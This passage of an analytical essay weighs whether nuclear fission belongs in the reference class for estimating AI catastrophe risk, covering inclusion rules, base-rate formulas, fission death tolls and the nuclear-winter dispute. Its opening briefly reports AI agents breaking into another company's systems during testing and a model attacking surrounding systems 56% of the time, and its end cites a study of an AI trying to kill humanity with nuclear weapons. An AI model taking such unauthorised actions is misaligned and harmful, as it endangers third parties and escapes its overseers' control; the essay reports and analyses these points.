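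In practice, AI developers have to guard against both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. This means that Astra, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm if criminals used it, or if it took unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. The second had already happened during an earlier test, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that in simulated tests built around the hardest tasks of the same kind, with safeguards turned off, Astra's predecessor tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

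Unlike the bomb, AI might do great damage without anyone deciding that it should. That is a reason to think fission is an imperfect comparison, but hardly a reason to expect less danger from AI. Someone who attacks anonymously through software also may not have to expect the retaliation that a leader considering a nuclear attack does.

The last part of the case concerns ownership. Commercial firms answer to customers and courts, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this often makes them careful. They point out that among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving division and Cruise was about to close. They also acknowledge that the prospect of a company going out of business is little comfort if it is powerful enough to take civilisation down with it. Wide ownership also gives more people the means to do harm. One of the few reassuring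 facts about nuclear weapons is that only nine governments control them.

The contrast between government-owned bombs and private AI is also blurring. OpenAI, which sells its models commercially, announced in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would at first get access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, with access for defenders to widen later. Anton Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that American officials are considering restrictions on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Neither step would make AI a state monopoly. Nuclear power, meanwhile, has long been a business in many countries.

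Another defence of exclusion comes from debates about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is so different from nuclear technology that the comparison misleads policymakers into focusing too much on weapons and expecting too much from attempts to stop powerful models from spreading. This may be right about policy. But two technologies can need quite different controls and still both be capable of killing hundreds of millions of people, and a base rate of catastrophe concerns only that capability.

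### If the list gave the opposite answer

Suppose that a nuclear war in 1983 had killed a fifth of humanity. Fission would meet exactly as many of the economists' criteria as it does now, because none of them concerns deaths. Lipsey and his co-authors could still have published the same 24 entries in 2005. Very probably no one would then cite those entries to show that technology has a clean record, and people would correctly object that the list left out the one case that mattered. But anyone who would add fission after such a war must have some reason other than its narrow economic use for leaving it out now.

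A nuclear war would be new evidence of how dangerous fission is, and the arguer could sensibly change the estimate in response. But that evidence would not justify adding fission to the count only then, because whether fission is a comparable technology should not depend on how dangerous it is. If it is comparable after a catastrophe, it was comparable before, and should have been counted with whatever record it had.

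People are strongly tempted to choose a reference class for the estimate it gives, because the choice affects the estimate so much. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas-Groff reports starting estimates for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the classes used and how they are interpreted.

Writers who reach similar conclusions about AI sometimes treat fission in opposite ways. The economist Jeffrey Miron includes it in *Will AI Destroy the World*. He recalls that in 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization", and he answers, "They have not." He infers from this and five other examples that people overestimate the harm from new technologies. He allows that AI could be different, but would bet against it.

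Miron at least includes the hardest case, nuclear weapons. His other examples support him less. Four of them, about the home computer, online shopping, the internet's effect on the economy and the iPhone, are predictions that a technology would have little impact, so they show that experts can badly underestimate change. Only the warning about nuclear weapons and the fear of mass unemployment from automation in the 1960s were predictions of serious harm. The scientists' warning was also conditional. They wrote that if war broke out, atomic bombs would be used and would destroy civilisation. Part of that prediction failed, since nobody used the bomb in the Korean War, which began in 1950. The worst of it remains untested, because nuclear-armed states have never fought an all-out war with each other.

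James A. Lewis takes the other course in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He regards the fear of AI as the latest in a series of false panics, including predictions of famine, overpopulation and the end of oil, but he makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls "unique in being the only technology ever built" that could cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests that memories of the nuclear threat, kept alive by films such as *Dr. Strangelove*, help explain why people now fear AI. He adds that the nuclear danger has shrunk because states have dismantled many of their warheads.

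Lewis may be right about the films, but "unique" describes the past, and another such technology could still appear. Someone who reasoned the same way in 1935 would have found no exception at all, and could have dismissed the idea of a bomb that destroys a city as another panic. By Lewis's own account, at least one technology has had the potential for existential catastrophe, which is a reason to include one such case in the record of potential dangers. Treating that record as empty is odd, although the case doesn't show that the next warning is correct, and Lewis's examples of failed warnings are relevant to that question.

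Bourgon uses the same case for the opposite purpose. He told the Canadian committee that some warnings about technology had been right, and added that people treat nuclear weapons "very differently from the Internet." He is correct about that, and his answer refutes the claim that such warnings are always false, but it doesn't show how often they are true. He also believes that AI differs in kind from all earlier technologies. If so, nuclear weapons aren't much evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe either.

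None of these three writers relies on the list of 24, and none is inconsistent. Together, though, they show that a person can include fission and be reassured, exclude it and be reassured, or include it and be alarmed. The economists had a principled reason for leaving fission out, but people who use their list to judge danger need their own reason. The reasons given so far mostly either also apply to iron and the airplane or do not show that AI is safer.

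### The opposite charge

A defender of the list can reply that adding only fission, out of everything the economists omitted, is also choosing a case for the answer it gives. People propose fission because it is frightening. Nobody proposes adding the laser, the screw or the shipping container to the reference class, although economists have discussed all three.

This charge is largely correct. Suppose the economists passed over twenty technologies, one of them dangerous. Adding only that one would give a class of 25 with one dangerous member, or 4%. Adding all twenty would give one in 44, or about 2%. The bias would be worse if someone built the whole class from technologies that frighten people now, because fears that came to nothing are easy to forget. Lewis's failed predictions are useful, even if his conclusion goes too far, because they include some of the warnings that a list of famous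 dangers would leave out.

The same objection applies to Silver's ranking. He gives nuclear weapons a 9 because they might have destroyed humanity, so a reference class for catastrophe made up of technologies ranked 9 is partly selected for the danger it is used to measure.

But the defender can't use the charge to restore the original list. How frightening fission is shouldn't decide whether it is included, and the objection that economic breadth has little to do with danger still stands. Both sides need a test for inclusion that doesn't refer to how dangerous a technology turned out to be, and they have to accept everything else that passes it.

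## Choosing a rule that decides what else comes in

An inclusion rule is a test for which technologies enter the reference class. A forecaster states it in advance and applies it to every technology alike. Any rule that admits fission will also admit other technologies, some of which weaken the case for worrying about AI.

Three rules could decide which technologies count. Under the breadth rule, a technology counts if people use it across most of an economy, which is roughly what the economists require. Under the capacity rule, it counts if it could cause a near-global catastrophe, whether someone deliberately causes one with it or loses control of it. Under the fear rule, it counts if, while it was new, informed people seriously feared that it threatened humanity.

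| Technology | Breadth rule | Capacity rule | Fear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Narrowly fails | Passes | Passes |
| Gunpowder | Narrowly fails | Fails | Fails |
| Chemical weapons | Fails | Probably fails | Passes |
| Biological weapons | Fails | Passes if contagious | Borderline |
| Recombinant DNA | Passes, as part of biotechnology | Probably passes | Passes |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Fails | Fails, because too slow | Fails |
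| Fossil fuels | Passes, through engines | Fails, because too slow | Fails |

Several of these verdicts are debatable, and the reasons for them show where each rule needs tightening.

### What each rule brings in

A forecaster could relax the breadth rule until fission qualifies, as Ruttan in effect did. But gunpowder would then have a similar claim, since miners and canal builders blasted rock with it long before dynamite, and the laser and the shipping container would also have to be included. Nearly all the additions would be harmless, so the relaxed rule is an odd choice for someone worried about danger. Fossil fuels qualify easily, but the list of 24 already covers most of their history through the steam engine and the internal combustion engine.

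The capacity rule depends on what "could" means. With enough soldiers and enough time, armies could kill a tenth of humanity with rifles. A more usable version counts only technologies that would let a small number of people do it within a few years. Gunpowder fails that test, and chemical weapons probably do too. In theory, the Cold War stockpiles of nerve agent held enough doses to kill everyone many times over, but gas disperses in the wind and an attacker has to deliver it to each place separately. In the First World War, gas caused about 90,000 of some nine million military deaths.

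Once released, a contagious pathogen spreads without further deliveries. Smallpox killed about 30% of the people it infected, and Ken Alibek, a former senior official of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said the programme produced tonnes of the virus. Freitas-Groff adapts a model by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, which extrapolates from the death tolls of smaller attacks, and estimates a chance of about 1 in 11,500 that a wartime biological attack would kill all 8 billion people. The chance of killing a tenth of them must be higher. This chance also changes over time. In 1970 vaccination still protected much of the world against smallpox, but few people born since 1980 have any protection.

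Recombinant DNA technology, which splices genes from one organism into another, passes the capacity rule mainly because it helps people alter pathogens. Biological weapons pass for much the same reason, so a forecaster who includes both partly counts the same danger twice.

Fossil fuels and ozone-destroying chemicals fail to qualify more because their harm is slow than because it is small. Beard and Bronson, in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, place environmental breakdown beside nuclear weapons as a continuing threat to human survival. Freitas-Groff's tables include an estimate by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong that climate change and nuclear war each have a 1 in 2 million chance per year of ending human life or causing a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Someone who accepts those figures may wonder why a near-global catastrophe has to happen within a few years to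 count. The same time limit excluded the epidemics that followed the three-masted ship to the Americas. The limit is part of the definition of the outcome, but it also affects which technologies qualify, so a forecaster who drops it has to reconsider both.

One clear advantage of the fear rule is that AI passes it, so the class consists of technologies that were once in the position AI is in now. Fission passes because physicists on the Manhattan Project seriously considered whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and many of them warned of nuclear war soon afterwards. Chemical weapons pass too. Between the wars, many Europeans expected aircraft to gas whole cities, and by the autumn of 1938 the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks. The gas raids never came. Recombinant DNA passes because biologists called for a pause in 1974, although most of them feared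 new diseases rather than the end of humanity. Mr. Hardy's example of people who thought that a car travelling at 100 km an hour would kill its occupants does not qualify, because they feared only for the occupants.

Biological weapons are borderline because armies have tried to spread disease for centuries, and it is hard to say when the weapon was new.

The fear rule misses dangers that nobody foresaw. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, the American chemist who introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, inhaled one and used it to blow out a candle to show that they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned 44 years later that these chemicals would destroy ozone. The rule also misses fossil fuels. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how much the planet would warm with extra carbon dioxide, and he looked forward to the milder weather.

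It also favours recent technologies. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) finds that people have understood only for the last couple of centuries that humanity might go extinct. The Chinese alchemists who discovered gunpowder in the ninth century were therefore unlikely to warn that it could end humanity. They could have feared a weapon that killed a tenth of the people they knew of, but there is no sign that they did.

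"Seriously" also needs a definition. In 2008 a few critics went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Almost no physicists agreed. If a few objectors are enough to include a technology in the class, the class will contain many false alarms and the base rate will fall.

Each rule also produces a different kind of number. The breadth rule gives the share of widely used technologies that end in catastrophe. The fear rule gives the share of warnings that come true. The capacity rule gives the share of technologies able to cause a catastrophe that go on to cause one, and that is only part of what a forecaster needs for AI:

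P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(catastrophe, if capable)

Suppose one in ten capable technologies ends in disaster, and AI has a one in five chance of becoming capable. The estimated chance that AI becomes capable and ends in disaster is then 2%. Someone who applies the 10% directly to AI has assumed that AI will become capable, which is much of what people disagree about.

### Freitas-Groff's threatening inventions

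Freitas-Groff made a count of this kind in an essay that won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. He went through an online timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he felt he "could construct a story" about a risk of something like extinction. This variant of the fear rule includes inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared, whether or not anyone did. It can therefore include very old inventions, but someone in the 2020s has to decide what a medieval observer would have found frightening.

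No invention has caused human extinction, so *s* in the Jeffreys formula is zero and the formula simplifies:

0.5 / (*n* + 1) = 1 / (2 + 2*n*)

He counted *n* in three ways. First, he grouped the inventions into distinct categories, so that an invention and the later one that made it obsolete count as one. Second, he counted every threatening invention separately. Third, he estimated what share of today's emerging technologies could plausibly threaten extinction, and used that share to work out how many past technologies he would have found threatening. The results below are chances of extinction within ten years of the invention.

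| Way of counting | Implied *n* | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories | 10 | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| Separate inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Projected from emerging technologies | About 7.5 | 5.9% | 46.1% |

The upper bound is the chance of extinction per invention at which *n* inventions would have had only a 1% probability of producing no extinction, or 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*). The essay gives the percentages, and one can solve this formula for the *n* used for each.

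The highest estimate is about eleven times the lowest, although all three come from the same history and the same formula. The estimate depends almost entirely on whether inventions such as the musket and the rifle count as one threat or two. His fifty-year estimates are slightly higher, at 5.0%, 0.6% and 6.3%, because the implied counts are lower, at 9, 81 and about 7. The counts presumably fall because some inventions are less than fifty years old, so the higher estimates aren't evidence that inventions become more dangerous with age.

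The essay puts its list of inventions in a separate worksheet and does not explain how it classifies nuclear weapons. They might be one category, or several inventions such as the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. Either way, they would count as zeros because no nuclear war has caused an extinction. If they are one of the ten categories, taking them out would raise the estimate of AI risk from 4.5% to 5.0%.

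These are estimates of human extinction, so they can't simply be used as a base rate of near-global catastrophe. None of these inventions has caused either outcome, so for a given *n* the formula gives the same figure for both, although killing a tenth of humanity must be at least as likely as killing everyone. More inventions could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity than all of it, so lowering the threshold also increases *n*, which reduces the estimate when it should rise.

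Freitas-Groff says that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective. He suggests treating even his main estimates as upper bounds, because they start from 50% and leave out everything else people know, such as the fact that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. In the same essay he collects estimates for specific threats, including asteroids, biological attacks and nuclear war. Their weighted average is about 0.005% over fifty years. His estimate for threatening inventions is 3.9%, roughly 700 times higher, which supports his warning about starting from 50%.

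Freitas-Groff gives the inventions much less weight than two other classes: those specific threats and the effect of newly intelligent species on other animals. But in a discussion of the essay, he said that his final estimates of the dangers of AI were higher than the essay's starting estimates.

### Drawing from an urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of gray. Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything.

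Bostrom counts fission as a gray ball and asks what would have happened if it had been black. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the extraction of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's black-ball case, it would have needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

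Szilard could then have tried to keep the secret, but he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stay silent. If the American government had closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have found it anyway. In Bostrom's optimistic version, after a few cities were destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries and to watch everyone closely enough to enforce the ban. In his pessimistic version, societies break up into factions that fight each other with nuclear weapons until nobody can build them any more. Bostrom writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

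In 1933, Szilard did not know whether enriching uranium would be easy or difficult, and a forecaster in his position would have had to allow for both possibilities. The difficulty follows from the laws of physics, so one can object that it was not luck in the ordinary sense, but no one following that forecaster's reasoning could have ruled out the worse case. The same goes for ozone. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said that if industry had developed bromine compounds in place of the similar chlorine ones, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared.

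This makes the capacity rule awkward to apply to a new technology. After more than eighty years of work on fission, people know roughly what it can and cannot do, but they are much less sure about AI. Judging both by what is known today would make the comparison uneven. The rule should set a date, such as ten years after the first working version, and judge every technology by what experts knew then, as the fear rule already does.

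The urn comparison also assumes that the balls still inside are like those already drawn, and any base rate taken from past inventions makes the same assumption about future ones. But inventors look for particular things, and later inventions build on earlier ones, so future inventions could be more dangerous than past ones, or safer if some of them protect people.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. His hypothesis concerns only a world in which governments can't reliably stop small groups, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and a few people are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is moving towards cases like the easy bomb, and warns against relying too heavily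 on government to prevent them.

Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. This is close to the threshold used here, but his definition of technology is far broader and includes scientific ideas, ways of organising institutions, and ideologies. A forecaster who counted all of those would have thousands of cases, and the Jeffreys estimate would fall almost to zero.

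### One entry or two

Reactors and bombs both rely on the chain reaction Szilard thought of, so fission could be one entry or two. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in effect uses two, since its list of past inventions groups the atomic bomb with assault rifles and radar, and nuclear power with fracking and solar panels.

Splitting fission into separate entries for the reactor and the bomb can hide the danger, because the reactor alone has a clean record. Splitting iron or the airplane would do the same. Splitting can also isolate the danger, because if someone enters only the bomb, the class contains a single device designed to kill, which is a poor guide to a technology with mostly peaceful uses.

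Splitting each of the 24 technologies into two entries, one peaceful and one military, would change the estimate without adding any evidence. With no catastrophes in the record, the estimate would fall to 0.5/49, or 1.0%, half the original figure.

There are reasons to separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons. About thirty countries run power reactors, far more than have nuclear weapons, and ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a bomb. But the same kind of plant can enrich uranium for either purpose, and reactors produce plutonium. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

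The best solution is to divide the old technologies as finely as the new one. People who cite the record of general-purpose technologies usually want an estimate for advanced AI as a whole, including military uses and misuse. For that estimate, fission should be one entry covering the reactor, the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. Someone estimating the danger from AI in hospitals could reasonably use the reactor alone.

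### Writing the rule down first

Nobody can choose a rule without knowing the outcomes, since everyone knows about Hiroshima and the wars that didn't happen. But a forecaster can make it harder to adjust the reference class to fit a preferred answer.

1. Write down the outcome, including the number of deaths and the time limit, and which form of AI the estimate is for.
2. State the rule in a sentence or two, using only what people could have known at a fixed age of the technology, such as ten years. For the fear rule, say how many experts must have raised the alarm, and where.
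3. Say what counts as one technology, and check that AI counts as one under the same definition.
4. Take a long list that someone else compiled for another purpose, and go through all of it. Ask a person who expects the opposite answer to judge the doubtful cases.
5. Keep two versions of the class, one with the doubtful cases and one without.
6. Publish both lists, and only then enter what each technology did. If the rule changes after that, report the estimate under the old rule as well.

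## Scoring what fission has done and what it could do

A forecaster who includes fission in the reference class has to record whether it has caused a near-global catastrophe, as with the other technologies. Fission has killed people through bombs dropped on cities, reactor accidents and fallout from weapons tests.

### The deaths so far

Nobody knows exactly how many people died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, because the bombs destroyed many of the records. The historian Alex Wellerstein traced the published estimates in 2020 and found that they cluster around two totals. American investigators in the 1940s arrived at about 110,000 for both cities, and a reassessment led by Japanese scientists in the 1970s arrived at about 210,000. Later cancers added comparatively few deaths. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a Japanese-American institute that follows the survivors, estimated that the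 bombs had caused 500 to 600 cancer deaths among roughly 87,000 of them by 2000.

The toll from weapons tests is much harder to estimate. From 1945 to 1980, five states exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the open air, and the fallout gave almost everyone on Earth a small extra dose of radiation. Doctors can't tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other, so researchers have to calculate the deaths. They usually assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small, and a tiny risk multiplied by billions of people gives a large number. On that basis, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors who campaign for disarmament, estimated in 1991 that fallout would cause 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. Most of the 2.4 million deaths would be spread over thousands of years, because carbon-14 from the tests decays slowly.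 In 2005, American government scientists estimated about 11,000 deaths among people who had lived in the United States since 1951. If very small doses do less harm than the method assumes, all these figures are too high.

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll vary mainly with the area they cover. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three worst-affected governments, expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. In 2006, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range from 6,700 to 38,000. A report for a Green member of the European Parliament that year gave a worldwide estimate of 30,000 to 60,000.

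The evacuation at Fukushima in 2011 killed far more people than the radiation has. The Japanese government has attributed one death, from lung cancer, to radiation, while local officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the hardships that followed the disaster. Many of those who died were elderly people moved out of hospitals and care homes. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson calculated in 2012 that radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100.

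The highest figures for each case add up to about 2.7 million deaths, a third of one per cent of the threshold, and nearly all of those come from the long tail of the fallout estimate. Only deaths within a few years count under the definition, and these number a few hundred thousand at most. Uranium mining and accidents at weapons plants would add to the total but leave it far below 800 million, so fission's observed score is 0.

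### The weapons that exist now

That score covers eighty years in which states used two nuclear weapons in war and built tens of thousands. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Russia had 5,459 and the United States 5,177, together 87% of the total. China had about 600, France 290, Britain 225, India 180, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 50. About 9,600 warheads were in military stockpiles, including about 3,900 on missiles or at bomber bases, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement.

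The total peaked at around 70,000 in 1986, so Lewis is right that the arsenals have shrunk. In 1950, the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. A war that year would have been terrible for the cities hit, but it could hardly have killed a tenth of humanity. Any capacity fission has for a near-global catastrophe came later, as the arsenals grew and began to include hydrogen bombs.

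### From burning cities to famine

Even now, the explosions alone would probably not kill that many people. The argument that a nuclear war could depends mostly on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests.

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast breaks gas pipes and leaves rubble that can smoulder and then burn. If enough fires burn close together, they can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises so strongly that it draws in wind from every side. A firestorm formed in Hiroshima but not in hilly Nagasaki.

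How long the smoke stays in the air depends on how high it rises. Nearly all weather happens in the lowest 10 to 15 km of the atmosphere, and soot there comes down within days or weeks, much of it in rain. In the stratosphere, the dry layer above, soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the black particles, which warm the surrounding air and rise with it.

Soot at that height spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools, rainfall declines in many regions, and crops no longer have enough warm weeks to ripen. Once stored food runs out, governments that normally export grain are likely to keep it at home, so people can starve even in countries far from the war that suffered no direct damage.

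In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues made the most detailed attempt to follow this process to the end. They started from six amounts of soot in the stratosphere, calculated the change in climate for each, and fed the results into models of the main crops and of ocean fishing. Average temperatures over farmland fell by up to 1.5°C with the smallest amount and by almost 15°C with the largest. In the last ice age, the world was about 5°C colder than it is now. The smallest amount reduced calories from the main crops by 7% over the first five years, and the largest reduced them by about 90% in the third and fourth years.

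| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
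| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan, and the last describes a war between Russia and the United States with its allies. The shares count only people without food, out of the 6.7 billion who lived in the countries studied in 2010. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, the energy released by 15,000 tonnes of TNT.

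Every row except the first passes the threshold, but only because of famine deaths. Direct deaths in the largest war come to about 5% of the population, roughly half of the 10% required for a near-global catastrophe.

Some of the wars are also probably larger than real ones would be. India and Pakistan have about 350 warheads between them, fewer than the 500 in the fifth row. A yield of 100 kilotons is more than twice the largest either has claimed in a test. The war with 250 small weapons would use about 70% of their combined stocks.

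The hunger figures are calculations based on assumptions about how food would be used and shared, rather than predictions in the ordinary sense. Xia and her colleagues divided each country's food so that as many people as possible received 1,911 kilocalories a day, and counted everyone else as starving by the end of the second year. They assumed that half the crops normally fed to livestock went to people instead and that all international food trade had stopped. The trade assumption makes a large difference, since they calculated that stopping trade without any war would leave about 5% of people without enough domestic food. If countries shared food evenly, wasted none of it and fed people all the crops now given to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot.

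Sharing on that scale is unlikely, but people would probably adapt to some extent. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for a United Nations panel, mentions research in which continued trade, new food sources and fast international aid prevent many or perhaps all of the famine deaths. It also mentions studies in which even a smaller nuclear war severely disrupts trade. Xia and her colleagues left out several things that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer.

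### The dispute over soot

The more basic disagreement is about whether the soot would get so high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory re-examined the war in the first row of the table. Earlier studies had assumed a height for the smoke, but Reisner's team simulated the fires, using a suburb of Atlanta as the city, and tracked the smoke as it rose. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than the 5 million the other group had assumed. But the great majority stayed below about 12 km, where rain could remove it, and the team found no nuclear winter.

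They also ran their climate model with an assumed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, and it produced about as much cooling as the Robock and Toon group had found. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do to the climate, but disagree about how a city would burn.

Robock and Toon replied in 2019 that a suburb of Atlanta contains much less to burn than a crowded city in India or Pakistan, and that Reisner's team had simulated only the first 40 minutes of the fire. The Los Alamos scientists ran the model again with much more fuel and still found that little soot rose high enough. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter* thinks the evidence doesn't support dismissing firestorms, but also warns against confidence in either direction, because there are few studies and they approach the problem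 differently.

In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to where the scientists work. Those at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a nuclear strategy that nuclear winter would undermine, because a country that burned its enemy's cities would starve as well. He also complains that the laboratories' scientists don't work with the civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' studies only once they are published.

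The complaint about working together is a good one. The argument from interests is weaker, since many of the university scientists have campaigned against nuclear weapons, and neither group's motives are evidence of how high soot rises. The findings also don't divide perfectly between weapons laboratories and universities. In 2020 a team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found that the effect on the climate depended on the amount of fuel. Fires in lightly built areas had little effect, but in their model intense fires in dense cities could cool the climate noticeably.

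Past fires partly support each side. In 1991 Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who first proposed nuclear winter, warned that smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells might reach the upper atmosphere and disrupt harvests in Asia. Most of the smoke stayed below about 6 km. But large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 put smoke into the stratosphere, and sunlight lifted it further, as the theory predicts. Those fires contributed at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the table. All these fires are only rough tests of the theory, because none was a burning city and oil wells burn as separate plumes.

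At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent assessment, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout as instructed, and did not say which group was right. It concluded that scientists know too little about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns, how much soot the fires would produce and how much of it rain would remove. These uncertainties accumulate, so the famine estimate, which depends on all of them, is the least certain.

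The committee also proposed four wars for future studies to examine: one with 2,000 warheads, one with 400, one with 150 and one with a single warhead. The largest uses fewer than half the weapons in the table's last row, partly because the committee thought a country was more likely to use around half its arsenal than all of it. The committee also wanted a realistic mix of targets, since a warhead aimed at a missile silo in open country burns much less than one aimed at a city. The regional war of 150 warheads falls between the table's first row, which stays below the threshold, and the second, which passes it.

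Smaller wars weaken the case for a near-global catastrophe, but how much depends on how little soot it takes to kill 10% of the population. A straight line between the first two rows puts that amount at about 12 million tonnes, or 8% of the soot in the largest war. If Xia and her colleagues are roughly right about food and trade, their estimate of soot from a war between Russia and the United States could be ten times too high and the war would still kill a tenth of humanity. That margin is not enough if the Los Alamos scientists are right that almost none of the soot reaches the stratosphere.

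Even then, a war could cause famine by damaging infrastructure and trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that a limited exchange could raise food prices and break water, power and financial systems far from the explosions. A war that destroyed ports, refineries and fertilizer plants across North America, Europe and Russia would cut off much of the world's grain exports regardless of the weather. Nobody appears to have a good estimate of how many people would die that way.

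Further results may narrow the range, but slowly. The Academies recommended that several American agencies pay for research, but none had yet set up a programme, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of Toon's October 2026 lecture at Stanford. Measurements of smoke from burning buildings would bear directly on the dispute, but none exist. The United Nations last studied the question in 1988, and its General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a new panel on it. According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the panel has 21 scientists and a deadline of 2027. Its remit includes radiation, unlike the Academies'. The panel was still at work in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published that month by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons.

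For now, it seems more likely than not that an all-out war between Russia and the United States would kill at least a tenth of humanity, if only because it could cause mass hunger in two independent ways. The claim is much less certain for a war between India and Pakistan.

### Catastrophe and extinction

People who discuss these numbers often treat a catastrophe as if it meant human extinction. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports that a commission of 37 experts for the medical journal *The Lancet* put those two dangers at the top of a list of 17 threats to health, and that either "could end humanity as we know it". That phrase could describe the death of one person in ten or of everybody.

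The two outcomes differ greatly. In the worst case in the table, about 1.4 billion people still have food after two years. Conditions in Australia and New Zealand are milder than elsewhere, though many refugees might arrive.

In 2025, a team at RAND, an American research institute, examined whether an AI trying to kill every human could succeed using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if the AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter together would most likely leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less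 ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

The asteroid comparison can also be a cause for concern. Toon's lecture announcement describes the impact, which wiped out about 75% of known species, as physically similar to nuclear war but more extreme, and suggests that deaths from a nuclear war could approach the population of the planet. That would still leave survivors, and RAND's reasons for expecting them are good, but those reasons apply to present arsenals. Readers commenting on *nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, mostly agree with its title, but in one exchange a commenter points out that states once had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons and might build that many again.

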